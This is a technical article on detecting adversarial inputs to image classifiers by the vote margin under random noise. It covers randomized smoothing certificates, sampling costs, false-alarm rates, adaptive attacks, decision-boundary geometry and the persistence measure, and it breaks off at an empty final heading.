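# Detecting adversarial inputs by the vote margin under random noise

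## How votes under random noise become a test for tampering

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" for a photograph or "spam" for an email. An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. For image classifiers built from neural networks, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Attackers usually find it with the same calculus that trains the network. They compute how the classifier's error responds to each pixel, then shift the pixels in the direction that increases the error. The standard attack of this kind, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps and after each one pulls the result back within a limit on the total change.

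Some proposed detectors make many copies of an input, add separate random noise to each, classify every copy and count the labels as votes. Most clean inputs keep their label under moderate noise, but many adversarial inputs do not, and their votes split between labels, for geometric reasons explained in the next section. A narrow margin for the leading label is therefore a possible sign of tampering.

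### Perturbations, budgets and noise

An input x is a list of d numbers. A colour image has three per pixel, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The base classifier f is the ordinary model, which gives each input one label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ and succeeds if f(x + δ) is wrong. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change that the defender assumes the attacker will make. It must be stated with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of δ. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates.

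*GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving detectors from one neural network to another, uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker can change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the length of the whole perturbation. A perturbation of length 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8, according to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

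The defender adds Gaussian noise, drawing an independent random number for each coordinate from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise level. At σ = 0.25 on a 224-by-224 colour image, the noise has an ℓ2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times that of a perturbation of length 0.5. But the noise has no preferred direction, and a classifier's label often survives it even when a much shorter, well-aimed perturbation would change the label.

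### From vote shares to a detection rule

Fix an input x and a noise level σ. The vote share of label c is the probability that the base classifier returns c on a noisy copy:

p_c(x) = P[ f(x + η) = c ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Write p_A for the largest share and p_B for the second largest. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest share, and the vote margin m is that label's lead over the runner-up:

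g(x) = the label c with the largest p_c(x)

m(x) = p_A − p_B

The margin runs from 0 for a tie to 1 for a unanimous vote. If only two labels receive votes, a top share of 0.9 gives a margin of 0.8. This margin differs from the logit margin, which is the gap between the two highest raw scores that f computes for a single input. A network can have a large logit margin at x and still change its label on half of the noisy copies.

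No practical formula gives a neural network's vote shares under noise, so the defender has to estimate them by sampling. Microsoft's *Denoised smoothing* describes the basic procedure, which is to make noisy copies of the image, run the base classifier on each copy, and take the majority label. A detector also compares the vote margin with a threshold τ.

1. Draw n noise vectors and add each one to its own copy of x.
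2. Run f on the n copies and count the labels. Call the two highest counts n_A and n_B.
3. Estimate the margin as (n_A − n_B)/n.
4. Flag the input if the estimate falls below τ. Otherwise accept the label.

The defender chooses τ beforehand by running steps 1 to 3 on a set of clean inputs. If τ is set so that 1% of those inputs fall below it, the detector will flag about 1% of future clean inputs of the same kind, which is its false positive rate. This calibration needs no adversarial examples, but measuring the detection rate, the fraction of successful adversarial inputs that the detector flags, requires testing it against actual attacks.

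A system that reports f(x) to its users must also check whether f(x) matches the winner of the vote. Noise can undo an attack so thoroughly that the original label wins by a wide margin, and the mismatch is then the sign of tampering. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) similarly adds weak Gaussian noise to radiology images and treats a marked change in the prediction as evidence of an attack. Other detectors use a vote but alter the input in other ways. *AEGIS* (2026) applies flips, blur, brightness changes and JPEG compression to each image, and one of its five measures is the fraction of altered copies that disagree with the majority label. For Gaussian noise, that fraction would be 1 − p_A.

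### What a wide vote guarantees

Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within a certain distance of x, the certified radius:

R = (σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the standard normal distribution. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If x moves by an ℓ2 distance of less than R in any direction, g still returns the same label. With σ = 0.25 and two competing labels, a top share of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.32, while a top share of 0.6 certifies only 0.06.

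The proof works by finding the worst base classifier consistent with the vote. Moving the input by δ shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that give the top label a share of p_A at x, the one whose top label loses the most votes after this shift has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. That label's share drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ), and the two expressions are equal when ‖δ‖ equals R. Because this worst case exists, the shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. The theorem holds regardless of the architecture or training of f.

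The radius usually increases with the vote margin, and AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) describes the radius as a function of the margin by which the majority wins. That description is exact for two labels but only approximate for more. For example, vote shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give a radius of 0.52σ, while shares of 0.5 and 0.1, with the same margin of 0.4, give 0.64σ.

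The guarantee covers the neighbourhood of whatever input arrives, but it doesn't establish whether the label is right or whether someone had already changed the input. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) base their criticism of certified defences on this gap. If a wrong label wins enough votes at an adversarial input, that input receives a certificate like any other, and the radius then bounds the distance to some other label, possibly the true one. They allow that adversarial inputs may tend to have smaller radii, because they lie close to decision boundaries, but call this "only a heuristic". That describes the general vote-margin test fairly, but it is too strong where the attacker has a small, known budget and the clean input had a wide vote margin, since the theorem then caps the vote for any wrong label, as a later section proves.

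Cullen and colleagues also show how much a certificate shrinks when the attacker's perturbation is measured in a different norm. On a 32-by-32 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers all ℓ∞ perturbations only up to 0.5/√3072, or about 2.3/255, well below the 8/255 limit used in many experiments.

### Abstaining because the count is too close

The label with the most votes in a finite sample may not be g(x). Cohen and colleagues guard against this with a prediction procedure called PREDICT. It draws n votes, takes the two highest counts and computes the probability of a split at least that uneven if the two labels were equally likely. This probability is the p-value of a two-sided binomial test. If it is at most a chosen level α, PREDICT returns the leading label. Otherwise it abstains. The chance that it returns a label other than g(x) is then at most α.

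PREDICT's abstention rule resembles the detection rule, but it tests whether the defender has drawn enough votes to know which label is ahead. Suppose the true shares are 0.58 and 0.42. A count of 58 to 42 has a p-value of about 0.13, so at α = 0.001 PREDICT abstains. A count of 5,800 to 4,200 has a p-value far below 0.001, so PREDICT returns the leading label. A tampering test that flags margins below 0.5 would flag both counts, because the extra votes leave the margin at 0.16.

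The effect appears in experiments that ran PREDICT with σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001 on clean images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The table lists the abstention rates alongside two quantities derived from the binomial distribution.

| Votes per input | Standard error of a vote share of 0.9 | Smallest two-label margin that PREDICT accepts | Abstention on clean ImageNet images |
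|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.11 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 1% |

Many of the close votes came from images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong even with more votes. Increasing the number of votes from 100 to 10,000 cut abstentions by 11 percentage points, with correct labels rising by four points and incorrect labels by seven. A narrow vote on a clean image is therefore a reasonable sign of an ordinary mistake, but it is not evidence of an attack.

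An attacker can also cause abstentions deliberately. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius may reduce the top label's share of the votes to just over one half, so PREDICT often abstains even though g still assigns the right label. The same perturbation would set off a margin test. An attacker could therefore disrupt a service, or exhaust the people who review its alarms, without causing any wrong labels.

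Chance in the sampling can also mislead attackers and their reviewers. In a dispute over a claimed attack on smoothing, *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) argues that a wrong majority in one batch of votes proves little unless the vote gap between the wrong label and the correct one is significant.

### How many votes, and at what cost

The standard error of a vote share p estimated from n votes is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a true share of 0.9, it is 0.03 with 100 votes and about 0.0095 with 1,000, so cutting the error to a third takes roughly ten times as many runs of the classifier. The margin has a larger standard error than the share. When two labels take all the votes, it is twice as large (0.06 and 0.019 in the same two cases), because every vote one label loses goes to the other.

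Errors of this size matter near the threshold, where different draws of the noise can give different results for the same input. If a clean input has a true margin of 0.8 and the detector's threshold τ is 0.75, the detector will flag it by chance about one time in five with 100 votes, but less than one time in a hundred with 1,000 votes.

A margin test can work with hundreds or thousands of votes. A certificate usually needs more because it requires a reliable lower bound on p_A. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 votes per image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on 2019 hardware, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction from 100 votes. Most recent work on reducing this computation focuses on the certificate, though estimating vote shares with less computation would also help a detector.

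Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid running the network repeatedly by approximating it as linear around the input. From one pass they derive an approximate distribution of the class scores under noise. They then draw samples from a distribution over class probabilities, which takes far less computation than running the network again. They report that the method reduces computation by nearly a factor of ten on standard benchmarks and runs up to 494 times faster on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4.

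*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input. One pass through this network replaces 10,000 noisy passes, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of full sampling on four image datasets. The savings make up for the computation spent on training after 50,000 to 100,000 queries. Simpler methods that stop sampling early on easy inputs still averaged 5,883 and 7,281 passes per input on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

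A third approach gives up the guarantee for each input. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) calibrate a less compute-intensive substitute for the certificate so that, on average over future inputs, it wrongly approves at most a chosen fraction of them. On ImageNet, this cut the number of passes from 2,000 to 51, of which 50 were used to find the majority label. The share of images certified at a radius of 0.14 fell from 70% to 56%.

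It is unclear how far these savings carry over to detection. A tampering test most needs accurate vote shares on adversarial inputs, but the calibration of Park and colleagues assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the calibration set, an assumption that an attacker breaks. The average guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues extends to perturbed inputs, but they acknowledge that the error can exceed the chosen level for particular classes, and an attacker who can choose targets could look for those classes.

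### Why most alarms may be false

Zargarbashi and colleagues justify their certificate, which takes less computation, partly by the expectation that most inputs to a real system are clean. But when most inputs are clean, a detector's false alarms can far outnumber its real ones. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and runs a test with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The test catches 95 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean inputs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

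A flag still raises the odds that an input is adversarial from about 1:10,000 to about 1:105. Whether that is enough depends on what the defender does with flagged inputs. Running a second, more demanding check on 10,094 inputs may be practical even if rejecting them all would not be. For even half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.01%. If attacks made up a tenth of the traffic instead, more than nine in ten of the original test's alarms would be real.

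A false positive rate of 1% is also hard to achieve with this signal. Park and colleagues used classifiers trained on noisy images and conservatively estimated the top vote share of each clean test input from 10,000 votes. The estimate lay between 0.5 and 0.75 for 17% of inputs on CIFAR-10, 20% on CIFAR-100 (which has more classes) and 21% on Tiny ImageNet. Even on CIFAR-10, a detector that flagged every input with a top share below 0.75 would wrongly flag at least 17% of clean inputs.

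Some of these inputs are ambiguous. A photograph that shows two objects, or a handwritten digit between a 4 and a 9, may divide the vote because no single label clearly fits. Others are of such poor quality that a little added noise destroys the remaining evidence for the label. Compression can have a similar effect. The detector in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) looked for unstable responses across several deepfake classifiers, and it flagged low-quality JPEG versions of genuine photographs almost every time. It did not use a vote margin, but it also treated instability as a sign of an attack. The vote is harder to predict for unfamiliar inputs, such as an object that belongs to none of the classes. The classifier was never trained on a label for them, so the vote may divide or may go heavily to one arbitrary label.

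The test may fail on a classifier trained only on clean images, because noise may divide its votes on clean and adversarial inputs alike. Ordinary training sets contain almost nothing that resembles an image with strong Gaussian noise, and Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy falls sharply when the base classifier is trained without noisy images. A defender can retrain the classifier with noise, which takes effort and can lower accuracy on clean inputs, or use weaker noise, which may no longer divide the votes on adversarial inputs either.

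### Attackers who know about the test

Detection rates depend on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's knowledge, and for detectors the decisive factor is whether the attacker knows about the detector. An oblivious attack ignores the detector, while an adaptive attack tries to fool both the classifier and the detector. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) expresses this difference as an extra constraint on the adaptive attacker, who must get the malicious file past the classifier and also keep the detector's score on the accepted side of its threshold.

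An oblivious attacker needs only a perturbation δ within the budget that makes f(x + δ) wrong. An adaptive attacker also needs the wrong label to win the vote with a margin m(x + δ) of at least τ, so the classifier must assign that label to most of the noisy copies of x + δ. Whether such a perturbation exists within the budget depends on the classifier and the input.

Vote counts change in jumps, so they give PGD no gradient to follow. Attackers usually get around this by averaging the network's class probabilities over a batch of noisy copies. This average changes smoothly with the input, so the attacker can push it towards the wrong label. An evaluation that omits this step may report a high detection rate only because the attack had no usable gradient, a failure known as gradient masking. *Learning to Verify* (2026) observes that detectors can look effective against attacks on the classifier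 alone but fail when the attack also targets the detector's score. It recommends attacking each detector directly and reporting how often the attack succeeds. *GraphRectify* follows this practice with four attacks that each try to cause a wrong label and evade the detector at once.

Keeping the detector secret is a weak defence. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know the detector in full, since code is often public and outsiders can infer or steal the rest. It cites Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which says a system should stay secure even when everything about it is known. Drawing fresh noise for each query does little to hide the margin. The attacker cannot know the draw in advance, but if n is large, the margin depends on the noise distribution and hardly at all on the particular draw. An attacker who knows σ and has a copy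 of the classifier can therefore estimate the margin themselves, using as many votes as they like.

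## Why a perturbation that barely succeeds divides the vote

The vote at an input depends on how far the input lies from the decision boundary relative to the noise level. When the boundary is flat, the relation is exact. Take a two-class classifier that returns one label where wᵀx + b is positive and the other where it is negative. Its boundary is the flat surface wᵀx + b = 0, perpendicular to the vector w, and an input x lies at a distance from it of

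d = |wᵀx + b| / ‖w‖

Noise moves a copy of x in every direction at once, but only the component along w brings it closer to the boundary or takes it further away. The other components slide the copy parallel to the boundary and cannot change its label. The component along w is a single normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation σ, however many coordinates the input has. A copy changes label only if this number carries it more than d towards the boundary, so the label on x's own side has a vote share of

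p_own = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the CDF of the standard normal distribution. The other label gets the rest, which makes the margin 2Φ(d/σ) − 1. Cohen and colleagues derive the same expression to show that the certified radius of a linear classifier is exactly d.

The formula explains how a label can survive noise that is much longer than an adversarial perturbation. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a linear classifier that mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an input at σ = 0.1. Its boundary must be 0.23 from the input, whatever the number of coordinates. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical noise vector is 5.54 long, but its component towards the boundary is only about 0.1. An attacker who knows w can point the whole perturbation in that direction.

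### Attacks that stop at the boundary

The shortest path from an input to a flat boundary is perpendicular to the boundary and has length d. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes an attack based on this fact. A neural network's boundary curves, so the attack treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary of that approximation and repeats until the label changes. The search often ends on the boundary, so the attack finally multiplies the perturbation by 1.02 to reach the other side. For an input 0.60 from a flat boundary, this moves the input 0.012 past the boundary.

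The Carlini–Wagner attack, introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), also looks for the smallest change. It minimises the squared length of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty:

penalty = max( highest logit of any other label − logit of the target label, −κ )

With κ = 0, the penalty reaches its minimum as soon as the target label's score ties with the highest score among the other labels, and moving further into the target class would only lengthen the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe the resulting inputs as "only just classified as the target class", and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that slight further changes may undo the misclassification.

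When κ is positive, the attack must reach a logit margin of κ. For a two-class linear classifier, this puts the input κ/‖w‖ past the boundary, where w is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. The wrong label's vote share is then Φ(κ/(σ‖w‖)). The same κ gives a closer vote on a network whose logits change steeply, because the attack reaches the margin after a shorter distance.

Suppose σ = 0.25 and a clean input lies 0.60 from a flat boundary. Its label has a vote share of Φ(2.4) = 0.992 and a margin of 0.984. The table shows the vote after attacks that cross the boundary at a right angle and stop at different distances beyond it.

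| Overshoot past the boundary | Total perturbation | Vote share of the wrong label | Vote margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.532 | 0.064 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.655 | 0.311 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.788 | 0.576 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.945 | 0.890 |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.992 | 0.984 |

An attack that overshoots the boundary by 0.02 leaves the vote almost tied. To match the clean input's vote margin, the attacker must go as far past the boundary as the clean input was from it, which doubles the perturbation from the minimum of 0.60 to 1.20. A later section proves a version of this doubling for boundaries of any shape.

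However, the attacker only needs a margin of at least the detector's threshold τ, rather than one that matches the clean vote, and this takes an overshoot of σΦ⁻¹((1 + τ)/2). At τ = 0.5 the overshoot is 0.17 and the total perturbation is 0.77, which is 28% above the minimum. Raising τ to 0.9 increases the total to 1.01, but the detector then also flags every clean input within 0.41 of the boundary. When the boundary is flat, the margin test measures only distance to the boundary, so it treats clean and adversarial inputs at the same distance alike.

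A useful σ is well above the attacker's overshoot and well below the typical clean input's distance from the boundary. At σ = 0.01, an input 0.02 past the boundary keeps its wrong label on 97.7% of copies, so the noise is too weak to expose the attack. At σ = 1, even the clean input has a vote share of only 0.726. For some classifiers, the range of suitable σ is narrow. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, found that their ImageNet network tolerated noise of σ = 0.1 but their CIFAR-10 network only σ = 0.01.

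### Attacks that spend the whole budget

An attacker cannot have both the smallest perturbation and the most confident wrong label. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient-based attacks by how they handle this trade-off. Minimum-norm attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, look for the smallest change that causes a wrong label. Fixed-budget attacks look for the largest error within a given budget ε. PGD, the usual example, need not stop once the label changes, because the loss can still rise. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), such attacks typically finish on the surface of the allowed region, using the whole budget.

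If a full-budget ℓ2 attack moves an input straight across a flat boundary that was a distance d away, the wrong label's share of the vote is Φ((ε − d)/σ). The vote then depends on how much budget is left after the crossing. With ε = 0.80 and σ = 0.25, an input that started 0.75 from the boundary ends with a margin of 0.16, compared with 0.995 for one that started 0.10 away.

Before the attack, that second input had a margin of 0.31. A detector with τ = 0.5 would flag the clean version and accept the adversarial one. The same happens with any input whose distance from the boundary is less than half the budget. A detection rate measured against PGD therefore depends on the chosen budget and the test images' distances from the boundary, as well as on the quality of the detector.

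The common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 is large by this measure, since it allows an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 on a 32-by-32 colour image. An ℓ∞ attack shifts every coordinate by the same amount, so only part of that length lies along w. If the coordinates of w were normally distributed, that part would be about 80%, or 1.39. For the input at distance 0.60 and σ = 0.25, the perturbation would then overshoot the boundary by 0.79 and the wrong label would get a 0.999 share of the vote, provided that the boundary is flat and the wrong label's region extends that far.

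A fixed-budget attack can also produce perturbations much longer than the minimum. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size in every coordinate. They used the smallest step size that fooled a network on 90% of images. The fast gradient sign perturbations were on average 13 and 25 times as long as DeepFool's on two ImageNet networks, and about five times as long on one of the CIFAR-10 networks.

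The same attack can stop just past the decision boundary or well beyond it, depending on its settings. A Carlini–Wagner attack with a high κ goes well beyond the boundary, while PGD can stop close to it when run with the smallest budget that works. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tuned both attacks to minimise the distance from the original image, and their results show where the assumption of a flat boundary fails.

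### When the boundary curves

For clean inputs, treating the decision boundary as flat is a fair approximation. Ford and colleagues measured the noise level at which networks mislabelled 1% of noisy copies of each test image, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images lay close to the relation for a flat boundary. The largest departure came from a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial images, where the nearest errors were further away than expected from the noise results.

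Cohen and colleagues prove that with two labels and a flat boundary, the base classifier f and the smoothed classifier g always agree, because more than half of the noisy copies stay on the side where they started. The original label could then never win the vote at an input that f mislabels. Adversarial inputs behave differently. When Dziedzic and Krishnan altered each adversarial image with noise or compression before classifying it, the original label usually came back. Accuracy rose from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, not far below the 94% and 76% that the same networks reached on clean images. Gaussian noise did about as well as the other alterations.

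If the boundary were flat, those figures would have been below 50%. If accuracy averages 85% on one noisy copy of each image, the original label must win a majority vote on at least 70% of the images.

One explanation is that the attack has found a small pocket of wrong labels inside the region of the original label. Yu and colleagues argue that such pockets lie close to almost every natural image but fill so little of the space around the image that random noise rarely lands in one. A gradient attack can find a pocket because it follows the gradient instead of searching at random.

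A strip is the simplest pocket to calculate. Suppose f gives the wrong label only inside a strip 0.10 wide, with the original label on both sides, and the attack stops 0.02 inside it. At σ = 0.25, the wrong label's share is

Φ(0.08/0.25) − Φ(−0.02/0.25) = 0.157

The original label wins with 0.843 of the vote, a margin of 0.685. Even when the input is in the middle of a strip, the wrong label wins only if the strip is at least about 0.34 wide. If the 0.10-wide pocket is equally narrow in a second direction, with the input midway across, the wrong label's share drops to about 0.025.

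Measurements of curvature fit this account. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the largest second derivatives of the network's output were, on average, ten times as high at adversarial images as at the originals, so a linear approximation is less reliable at adversarial images. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) reports that the region around the clean image is much more stable than the adversarial regions, even though the adversarial regions are not isolated, since escaping them completely takes noise considerably stronger than the original distortion.

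If strength means ℓ2 length, that finding does not rule out pockets. On an image with 3,072 coordinates, noise with the same length as a 0.60 perturbation has a σ of only 0.011, which is too small to carry most copies back over a boundary 0.02 away. The noise has to be much longer than the perturbation to move most copies out of even a thin region.

### Three results of the vote

The vote on an adversarial input can therefore be divided, decisive for the original label, or decisive for the wrong label. The table gives one example of each at σ = 0.25, with the results of two tests: whether the margin is below 0.5, and whether f's label for the input differs from the winner of the vote.

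| Where the attack stops | Share of the wrong label | Result of the vote | Margin below 0.5? | f(x) differs from the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 past a flat boundary | 0.532 | Divided | Yes | No |
| 0.02 inside a strip 0.10 wide | 0.157 | Decisive for the original label | No | Yes |
| 0.60 past a flat boundary | 0.992 | Decisive for the wrong label | No | No |

The margin test catches only the divided vote. Comparing the winner with f(x) catches the strip, but it helps little with the divided vote, because f(x) is also the true winner there. The wrong label, f(x), would fall behind by chance about one time in four with 100 votes, and about one time in fifty with 1,000.

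A defender can combine the two tests by subtracting the largest vote share of any other label from the vote share of f(x). This signed margin is 0.064 for the divided vote and −0.685 for the strip, so a detector that flags values below 0.5 catches both. The input 0.60 past the boundary scores 0.984, the same as the clean input it came from, and no rule based on these vote shares can separate the two.

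To reach that position, an attacker needs a larger perturbation but not necessarily any knowledge of the detector. Dziedzic and Krishnan describe a "recovery window", a range of noise levels strong enough to undo the attack but weak enough to preserve the image's true label. An attacker closes the window by moving further from the original image, until any noise strong enough to undo the attack would also ruin the classifier's accuracy. They report that these larger perturbations remain imperceptible.

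An attacker who expects some form of noise can do this with less distortion. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, Dziedzic and Krishnan designed images against Laplace noise, allowing the attack a single adaptive step, and tested them on a classifier protected by Gaussian noise. The classifier labelled only 24% of them correctly, compared with 93% of clean images. This drop in accuracy shows that the original label had lost most of its votes, but it doesn't show the vote margins, since the wrong answers may have split among several labels.

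### Fooling the classifier or the vote

So far we have measured overshoot from the boundary of the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, has its own boundary, made up of the inputs where the two leading labels tie in the vote. A smallest-change attack on g stops just past that tie, so it leaves a divided vote whatever the shape of f's boundary, whereas a smallest-change attack on f does so only if f's boundary is nearly flat on the scale of the noise.

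The two attacks can also fool different systems. An input in a small pocket fools a system that reports f(x), but a system that reports g(x) returns the original label. An attack on g can succeed even when f correctly labels the attacked input without added noise.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, show that the choice of loss matters when attacking g. Let F_y be the probability that the network assigns to the true label y. An attacker can try to maximise either of two quantities:

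average of the losses = E[ −log F_y(x + δ + η) ]

loss of the average = −log E[ F_y(x + δ + η) ]

The average of the losses corresponds to an input that fools f despite the noise, while the loss of the average probability targets the smoothed network directly. Suppose there are two labels and two noisy copies of the input. One perturbation gives the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001 on the two copies, and another gives it 0.4 on both. The first splits the vote, while the second gives both votes to the wrong label. Yet the average of the losses is much higher for the first, 4.66 against 0.92, because a single extremely confident error dominates it. The loss of the average probability ranks them correctly, with 0.80 for the first and 0.92 for the second.

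Salman and colleagues note that earlier attacks on smoothing used the average of the losses and were not effective. Their attack uses the loss of the average, estimated from up to 128 noisy copies at each step. More copies did not substantially improve the attack, so each step needs far fewer copies than a certificate needs votes.

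## Measuring how much random noise a label survives

The calculations so far held the noise level fixed and counted the votes. We can also fix a share of the votes and find the noise level at which the label no longer receives that share. In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) call that level the input's persistence and compare it for natural and adversarial images.

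### Persistence

They call an input x (γ, σ)-stable if at least a fraction γ of its noisy copies keep the label that the classifier gives to x itself:

P[ f(x + η) = f(x) ] ≥ γ, where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The γ-persistence of x is the largest noise level σ* such that x is (γ, σ)-stable at every σ below σ*. Bell and colleagues generally set γ to 0.7. A value near 1 would require many more noisy copies of x, because the copies that change label would be too rare to count reliably in a small sample.

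A label with 0.7 of the vote leads by at least 0.4, so with two labels the 0.7-persistence is the noise level at which the vote margin first falls to 0.4. Persistence depends on the vote share of f(x) even when another label wins, so, like the signed margin, it is low both when the vote is split and when the vote returns to the original label. For a flat boundary at distance d, persistence is d/Φ⁻¹(γ), which is about 1.9d at γ = 0.7.

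Bell and colleagues estimate it by bisection:

1. Start with a lower noise level of 0.5 and an upper one of 1.5.
2. Halve the lower level until at least 70% of copies keep the label, and double the upper level until no more than 70% do.
3. Test the midpoint. If more than 70% of copies keep the label, the midpoint becomes the new lower level. Otherwise it becomes the new upper level.
4. Repeat step 3 until the share is close enough to 70% or the steps run out.

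If the share falls below 70% and then recovers as the noise grows, the search may find a later crossing instead of the first, and so return a noise level higher than the definition gives.

### Natural and adversarial images compared

The first experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Bell and colleagues took an image of a 1, attacked it towards each of the other nine digits, and classified 1,000 noisy copies at each of 100 noise levels up to 1.6. As the noise increased, the original kept its label well, while all the adversarial images quickly lost theirs. Across 1,800 natural and 1,800 adversarial images, the adversarial ones again tended to have much lower persistence.

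They then trained 14 networks of different sizes and attacked each with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that searches for a small perturbation. The table gives the average 0.7-persistence of 300 natural and 300 adversarial images on six of these networks. Regularisation penalises large weights, which keeps a network's function simpler.

| Network | Test accuracy | Natural images | Adversarial images |
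|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, strong regularisation | 86.9% | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| One layer, weak regularisation | 92.1% | 0.93 | 1.68 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 97.6% | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Convolutional, 4 channels | 97.4% | 0.35 | 0.027 |
| Convolutional, 64 channels | 99.0% | 0.81 | 0.087 |
| Convolutional, 512 channels | 99.2% | 0.79 | 0.093 |

On most of the convolutional networks, natural images kept their labels under five to thirteen times as much noise as adversarial ones. On the one-layer networks, adversarial images withstood more noise than natural ones. The perturbations needed to fool the most regularised one-layer network had an average ℓ2 length of 7.8, compared with 2.8 for the largest convolutional network. An image moved that far can end up deep inside the wrong label's region, where noise rarely changes its label.

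For ImageNet, Bell and colleagues used two older pre-trained networks, AlexNet and VGG16. They attacked photographs of goldfinches with PGD and five other methods, targeting 28 randomly chosen classes. Natural images had about three times the persistence of adversarial ones on AlexNet and 13 times on VGG16. An attack with momentum made perturbations about 30% longer than PGD's, and its images had 50% more persistence on VGG16, as we would expect from greater overshoot. Only the ratios are safe to use, because the tabulated persistence of natural images is around 0.015, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's plots of noise levels up to 2.

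These averages come from attacks that were not designed to survive noise. They show that the two groups of images differ, but not how many adversarial images a threshold would catch. Bell and colleagues also warn that adaptive attacks might defeat a detector based on persistence.

The label that won the vote was often neither the adversarial label nor the original one. For one goldfinch image attacked on VGG16, the original label led again over a short range of noise levels before other labels overtook it. In other examples it never led. A mismatch between f(x) and the winning label can therefore reveal tampering without identifying the true label. Dziedzic and Krishnan had recovered the original label for about 70% of their ImageNet images, so recovery seems to depend heavily on the network, the attack and the noise level.

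### A sudden drop at the boundary

An attack that stops just past a flat boundary also produces low persistence, so low persistence at an adversarial image doesn't by itself prove that the boundary curves. Measuring persistence along the straight line between a natural image and its adversarial version gives stronger evidence. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall steadily to zero at the crossing and then climb at the same rate on the other side. On VGG16, Bell and colleagues instead found a sudden drop right around the crossing. The choice of γ made little difference on one line and rather more on another, but on both lines persistence changed mainly at the boundary.

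They conclude that adversarial images sit inside cones or other sharply curved regions of the wrong class, with natural images outside. If a cone is narrow, most random noise moves an adversarial image just inside it back out, which changes the label, while a natural image just outside usually stays outside and keeps its label.

They also measured the angle at which such lines meet the boundary. To estimate the perpendicular at each crossing, they located many boundary points around it and took the direction in which those points varied least. Lines between two natural test images and lines from a natural image to an adversarial one both tended to cross at a slant, although the lines to adversarial images came closer to a right angle. From this they conjecture that adversarial images lie near regions enclosed by boundary surfaces that bend away from the natural class and meet these lines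 at shallow angles.

### Boundaries that random noise almost never reaches

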